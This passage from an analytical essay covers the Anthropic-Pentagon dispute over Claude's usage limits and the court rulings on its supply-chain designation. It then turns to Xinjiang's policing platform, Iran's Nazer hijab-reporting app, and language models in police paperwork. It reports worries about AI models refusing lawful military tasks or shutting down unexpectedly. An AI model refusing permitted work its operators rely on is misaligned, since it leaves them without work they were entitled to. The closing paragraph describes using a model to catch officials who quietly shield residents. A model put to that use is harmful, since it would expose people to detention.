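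Michael said the veto he had in mind came up at a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander with three minutes to respond to an attack can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had offered this as a way to loosen its limits, and she found no evidence that it wanted any other role in military decisions. Even so, if officers need a company's permission to break a rule, the company has a say in some operations.

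Refusals during an emergency are a separate worry, because an officer can plan around a refusal by Claude only if they know about it beforehand. Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The disagreement about the operation abroad made this seem more likely, because it left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as expected.

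The Pentagon also had reason to worry about depending on one supplier. Anthropic was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), and defence contractors had built Claude into their products. A restriction added in a model's next version would matter more if many systems relied on that model. The usual remedy is to buy from several companies, as Forethought recommends, and excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with one fewer to choose from.

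These are good reasons for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Anthropic never tried to prevent. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department "may choose its contractors". The lawsuits were about whether Hegseth could also label the company a threat to national security and bar contractors from using its products.

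### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws, and only an appeals court could review one of the designations. The law in Lin's case, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that a company that openly enforces limits in its contract is not an adversary in that sense. She struck down that designation, the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

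The other law, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It applies to "any person", not just an adversary, and covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously" add unwanted functions, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one (No. 26-1049).

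Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which doesn't depend on the supplier's motive. RedState quotes Katsas as saying he had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions". On his reading, manipulation went beyond a risk to a "certainty", because Anthropic openly admits to training its models this way.

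Lin had found that Anthropic couldn't technically enforce its usage policy, whereas Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be true, because Anthropic can't enforce its policy on a model it has already delivered but can train the next one to refuse some uses the contract forbids, along with some it allows.

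Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and should cover only subversion or deception. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a national security threat. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

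Her warning seems justified. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reading, the government could designate a company that rents out software because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can send out updates. Most ways a supplier's engineers might refuse a state, including a cut-off like the one Microsoft imposed on Unit 8200, would then be grounds for excluding the supplier. The ruling doesn't forbid engineers to train refusals into a model, but companies whose models refuse could lose military contracts.

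The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth excluded Anthropic. The Pentagon had worked with the company for about two years while it campaigned for AI safety and kept its limits in the contract. Katsas concluded that the reason was Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses". He thought it couldn't be the campaigning, since the Pentagon had tolerated that for so long. Lin observed that the Pentagon had tolerated the limits for just as long. She thought the reason was Anthropic's public criticism, which was new, because the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance".

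The refusal seems enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Lin was asked to rule on that part of his order and the appeals court was not, which may partly explain why their rulings differed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear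 the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence for the prediction unless we also know how many similar requests the court turned down.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, a few hours after Trump's order. According to thezvi in *AI #158*, the Pentagon let OpenAI choose its own "safety stack" (the training and filters that limit what a model will do) and let the model refuse requests. The Pentagon had therefore already accepted some limits on use, and it also made concessions on surveillance.

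If this account is right, OpenAI relied mainly on technical limits where Anthropic had insisted on contractual ones. Technical limits don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they are crude, as the example of the aerial photographs shows. Their value also depends on who runs them. A right to choose the filters would be worth little if they worked like the one in Claude Gov, which only records scores that the supplier can't see. In a memorandum to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

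OpenAI's arrangement is also closer than Anthropic's usage policy to what the appeals court called manipulation. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse military requests, it has deliberately restricted the model's function, and under the ruling the company's reasons don't matter. The Pentagon could probably designate OpenAI if the two fell out, though it isn't required to. Google's agreement carries less of this risk because it appears to require the company to help remove safeguards that block lawful uses.

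Some OpenAI and Google employees who build these rival models filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon found another supplier, OpenAI, within a few hours. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and he was right that others would accept his terms. Google and several other companies later accepted them too.

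Civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost as fast. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Replacing it was a separate task. The health department told its staff on 2 March to find out what depended on Claude and what else they could use. One of Anthropic's partners moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

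The military needed longer because contractors had built Claude into other systems. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could order a "clean break" and skip the delay and expense of reviewing every system separately. The Pentagon therefore didn't have to decide where Claude was dangerous, but engineers still had to find and replace each use of it.

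The 180-day deadline passed on 1 September. On 25 September, 204 days after the removal order, the government was still trying to get contractors to stop using Claude in their federal work, and National Law Review expected those efforts to speed up after the ruling. Contractors were getting requests to certify that they didn't use Anthropic's products, and some of the questions were hard to answer. For example, it is unclear whether the ban covers Claude inside an accounting program that a company uses for its whole business.

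Signing a replacement contract took hours, but moving the work took at least six months. An emergency replacement may take less time. Lin had blocked part of the government's action from late March, so some contractors could reasonably have waited to see who won. The Pentagon also had little reason to hurry, because its existing copies of Claude kept working. The Russian companies that postponed replacing SAP were in a similar position.

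If Anthropic had withdrawn all its engineers on 27 February, the Pentagon could have kept using Claude without interruption. Trump evidently valued the company's help, because he threatened it with criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate during the phase-out. But he needed that help for the move away from Claude, and Claude would have kept running if the move had gone badly.

The refusal threatened to be expensive for Anthropic, which told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. In its September ruling, the court noted that Anthropic's value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A company worth that much can afford to lose a $200 million contract, but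 few engineers at its competitors could promise their own employers the same.

The government still wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, the company announced a programme for using Mythos in cyber defence. Within days, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin took this as a sign that the government didn't really fear sabotage. These events also suggest that an AI developer's engineers have far more leverage over a model they haven't yet delivered than over one already on the customer's network, provided no competitor sells an equally good one.

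## Xinjiang's policing platform and the people who feed it data

Claude could run on the Pentagon's servers without Anthropic, but it could only work with the information officers gave it. A policing system needs far more input, because somebody has to record where people live, what they look like and which phones are theirs. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in western China, shows how much work this can take. Police use it to watch the whole region, including 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims.

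Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses the phone app that connects officials to the platform. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered a copy of the app to find out what it instructed officials to do. That version dates from November 2017, and the platform may have changed a lot since. The researchers also never logged in, so they saw the forms and instructions but not how the central system handled the answers.

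### What people enter and what machines supply

Officials filled in the app's forms during home visits, on the street and in the "political education" camps where the government detained people without trial. They entered each person's height, blood type and political affiliation, and sometimes their bank account, car colour and relatives' phone numbers. They could also mark somebody as one of 36 types of people singled out for special attention. These included people who had returned from abroad, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and people who seldom used their front door.

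Machines supplied other data. Cameras and checkpoints recorded where people went, and other devices picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that collected identifying numbers from the phones of people walking through, without notifying them. At petrol stations, cameras read number plates and drivers had to swipe their identity cards.

Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol wasn't the car's registered owner, the platform prompted an official to find out why. Other rules flagged people who stayed abroad "too long", stopped using their phones or had a relative with a new phone number. Human Rights Watch suspected that the system was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, though it couldn't tell how much advanced analysis the central computers did.

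### A man who borrows a welding machine

Suppose a man in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, borrows a welding machine to build a gate, and his household's electricity use jumps. The table follows this invented case through the platform. The later steps combine the app's forms with former residents' accounts and a leaked police bulletin.

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| An official visits the home and enters the residents' details and the electricity meter's number | Person |
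| The platform receives the meter readings, finds them unusual and sends an alert | Machine |
| An official visits and asks for an explanation | Person |
| The official picks a reason from a list and decides whether the police should look further | Person |
| Police question the man and search his phone | Person |
| Officials decide whether to release, watch or detain him | Person |
| An official enters the result | Person |
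| If he stays on the list, a checkpoint sounds an alarm when he swipes his identity card | Machine |
| A police officer responds to the alarm | Person |

People do seven of the nine steps. The official at the door has some freedom, because the list of reasons includes both "renovation" and cutting or welding tools with "no reasonable domestic use". If the official records the gate as a renovation, that might end the matter. Recording the tools as the reason could be dangerous, since one of the 36 types was somebody who "knows welding and how to make explosives".

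Officials also had to fill gaps between the government's own databases. When an identity card stopped appearing in the records, the platform assigned an official to find out why. Possible reasons included a hospital stay, criminal detention and political education, so the official could be searching for someone whom another part of the government had detained.

### One week in June 2017

The platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017, according to a leaked bulletin from the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to "education and training". They criminally detained 706, put 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they couldn't yet detain.

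Those four outcomes leave only 419 people, less than 2% of the total, whom officials might have cleared. The figures are a little unreliable, because the prefectures' own counts of flagged people add up to 24,612, and the English translation is rough. But officials seem to have almost never decided the platform was wrong. The government needed officials to find people and take them away, and perhaps didn't much want their judgment.

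If two officials had spent two hours on each flagged person, the week's cases would have taken

24,412 × 2 × 2 = 97,648 hours,

or a 40-hour week for about 2,400 people. That leaves out the guards in the camps and the long searches for people who had moved.

Collecting the records probably took much more work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies and public institutions to visit residents regularly. If Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims lived in households of four, and two visitors spent an hour in each home once a month, the visits would take 6.5 million hours a month, enough to occupy about 40,000 people full time. The 2,400 covers only part of the region, but the difference is still large.

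### How a watchlist goes stale

The bulletin lists problems officials had while checking the flagged people. Some had moved or left, some used phones or identity cards in other people's names, and some had died but other people were still using their documents. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same week, reports that the platform had found at least 4,122 people who had each opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card in under two years. These were probably phone accounts.

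If a share *c* of the entries goes out of date each year and nobody corrects them, the share still accurate after *t* years is (1 − *c*)^*t*. The table uses three invented values of *c* because there is no public figure for Xinjiang.

| Entries that change each year | Still right after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until fewer than 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 4.4 years |
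| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 2.1 years |
| 25% | 75% | 42% | 24% | 9 months |

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to change. But some people move every year and others never do, so a real list would probably lose accuracy quickly at first and then more slowly.

A person is also harder to lose than a single entry. Suppose that 25% of phone numbers and 10% of addresses change each year. After three years, if the two change independently, the chance that at least one is still right is

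1 − (1 − 0.75³) × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 84%.

When people move, they often change phones too, which would lower this figure. But an identity number normally lasts for life, and a face changes slowly enough that an old photograph may still help identify someone. Children born after the last update would be missing, though the police might not need their data for some time. Xinjiang collected fingerprints and other body data from residents aged 12 to 65, so the more urgent gap would be the children who turned 12 while nobody was updating the list.

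The platform treated many outdated records as evidence against the person. At least nine of the 36 types describe a mismatch between the records and real life, such as a household with more people than it had reported, or a phone in somebody else's name. If officials stopped correcting records, the platform would flag more people. If 1% of 13 million people stopped matching their records, the platform would produce 130,000 flags, more than five times as many as the four prefectures handled that week. An administrator could switch off a rule that flags mismatches, but would lose whatever use it had.

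A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described how a mismatch affected her family. An official phoned her mother in Xinjiang and asked how long she had had her phone number. When her mother said eleven years, he told her she was lying and that it was seven. Frightened, her mother accidentally hung up, then got a new SIM card with her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin, who was abroad.

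### Overwork, scores and careless answers

One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could keep up so many investigations indefinitely. The Party command's complaints included "mediocre handling" of cases and checks that officials had ignored. These failures could have come from exhaustion, carelessness or reluctance, and the command may not have known which.

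Officials were under strong pressure to detain people, but neither the bulletin nor the app sets a quota. Official documents used the slogan that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the app scored officials on the tasks they completed. This scoring may encourage bad data, because officials finish sooner if they tick the first plausible answer than if they look for the right one.

The people who feed data to the platform have almost none of what Silver calls marketplace bargaining power, because they are easy to replace. A new visitor needs a phone and some training, and the government can draft one from another office. An open strike would also be extremely risky. The app logged officials' locations when they submitted information and let supervisors follow their progress. The government also detained officials it considered disloyal, and officials from ethnic minorities were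 in particular danger.

Quiet resistance is more realistic, because an official who reports a renovation to protect a householder could pass for one who believed the householder. If one official in twenty always chose the most harmless answer and nobody checked, about 1,200 people could avoid further investigation in a week like the one in the bulletin. That would matter enormously to them, but the platform would still catch the other 95%.

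Entering false data is a worse form of protest because a deliberately wrong phone number creates a mismatch, which may send the police to the person the official hoped to protect. Checks by other officials also limit what one official can do. The Party command ordered both the old and the new locality to search for people who had moved, so a zealous official in one place could contradict a sympathetic one in the other.

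By contrast, a programmer who refuses to write a new rule may delay it for the whole region, but doesn't help anyone the platform has already flagged. The refusal is also more obvious and harder to excuse than a lazy answer on a form. Programmers are usually harder to replace than visitors, but they are probably easier to replace here than in a project that trains new AI models, because plenty of them can write a rule that compares a driver's name with a car's registration.

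If all the visitors stopped at once, the cameras and checkpoints would keep recording, and alarms would still sound for people already on the list. New flags would go unanswered from the first day, but the list might stay useful for months or years. The government could hardly replace 200,000 people in a week, so the visitors have a lot of leverage as a group, but they would need to organize under close supervision to use it. Sharp's warning about isolated objectors applies much more to the visitors than to engineers.

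### Machines that collect the data

A government can rely less on visitors by collecting more data automatically. Iran combines phone interception with camera footage and contactless card readers to identify people, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. A data door can detect somebody's new phone without anyone typing in the number.

Sensors are much less useful for explaining what they record. They can show that a phone has changed hands, but a person usually has to find out whether its owner sold it, lost it or gave it to a daughter. The state could have skipped that question and treated every mismatch as proof of guilt. If the 2017 figures are typical, this would have changed few outcomes, because the officials who did ask cleared hardly anyone. The state would still have needed people to make the arrests.

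China has so far kept adding people to monitor residents alongside its automated surveillance. Local governments divide neighbourhoods into small units to monitor residents more closely, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Governance* (2024) reports that the Communist Party expanded this "grid system" to make sure people complied with its policies.

### Volunteers with an app

In Iran, some people report others without being ordered to visit them. The Nazer app lets police and vetted members of the public report women who travel in vehicles without the compulsory headscarf. A user enters the number plate, place and time, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The app alerts the police and sends the vehicle's owner a text message saying that the police will impound the vehicle if the owner ignores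 the warning. An update in September 2024 extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport. Shaheen Sardar Ali, a member of the UN mission, told UN News (2025) that the technology was "very far-reaching and highly intrusive".

In January 2024 Filterwatch (2024), which monitors internet controls in Iran, found answers in the help section explaining that the app couldn't yet take reports about motorcycles, dog-walking or noise. Some users may have wanted to report these too. Organizations other than the police already had the app.

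Volunteers make refusal less effective because the government needs so few of them. Suppose that one person in 10,000 uses the app, and that a woman without a headscarf drives past 500 people a day. If every user who sees her reports her, the chance of at least one report in 30 days is

1 − 0.9999^15,000 ≈ 78%,

even though 99.99% of the public takes no part. Real users would miss many cars, but an informer network evidently doesn't need a majority's help.

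However, volunteers' reports may be unreliable. Filterwatch (2024) noted that Iranian law doesn't clearly define an improper hijab, so enforcement can depend on an individual's opinion. A user with a grudge against a neighbour could also report her falsely, and the police would need time to check.

The app also hasn't made all women obey the hijab rules. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* describes women walking through central Tehran with uncovered hair, and says the patrols that once policed their clothing have largely vanished from the streets. The rules remain in force, so this could reflect a political decision rather than a weakness in the technology. Some officials still wanted more people to enforce them. In October 2025, the head of Tehran's office for promoting virtue announced plans to activate 80,000 "trained personnel" to enforce the hijab, according to the UN Human Rights Council's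 *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026).

### Language models and the paperwork

Language models can take over some of the reading and writing in police paperwork, and by 2025 Chinese police were trying open models for this. It isn't publicly known whether the Xinjiang platform uses a language model.

Reading reports is a small part of the work. If officials had written 300 words about each of the 24,412 people flagged that week, reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken about 490 hours. The visits, at four hours of official time per person, would have taken 200 times as long. A model that turned recorded conversations into finished forms would save more time than one that read the reports. If typing took up a quarter of the visitors' time, it could save as much as 24,000 hours a week, though officials would still have to make the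 visits.

Supervisors could also use a model to catch quiet resistance. The model could compare thousands of forms and flag an official who reports a renovation at every house or describes ten families in the same words, patterns that an overworked supervisor might never notice.
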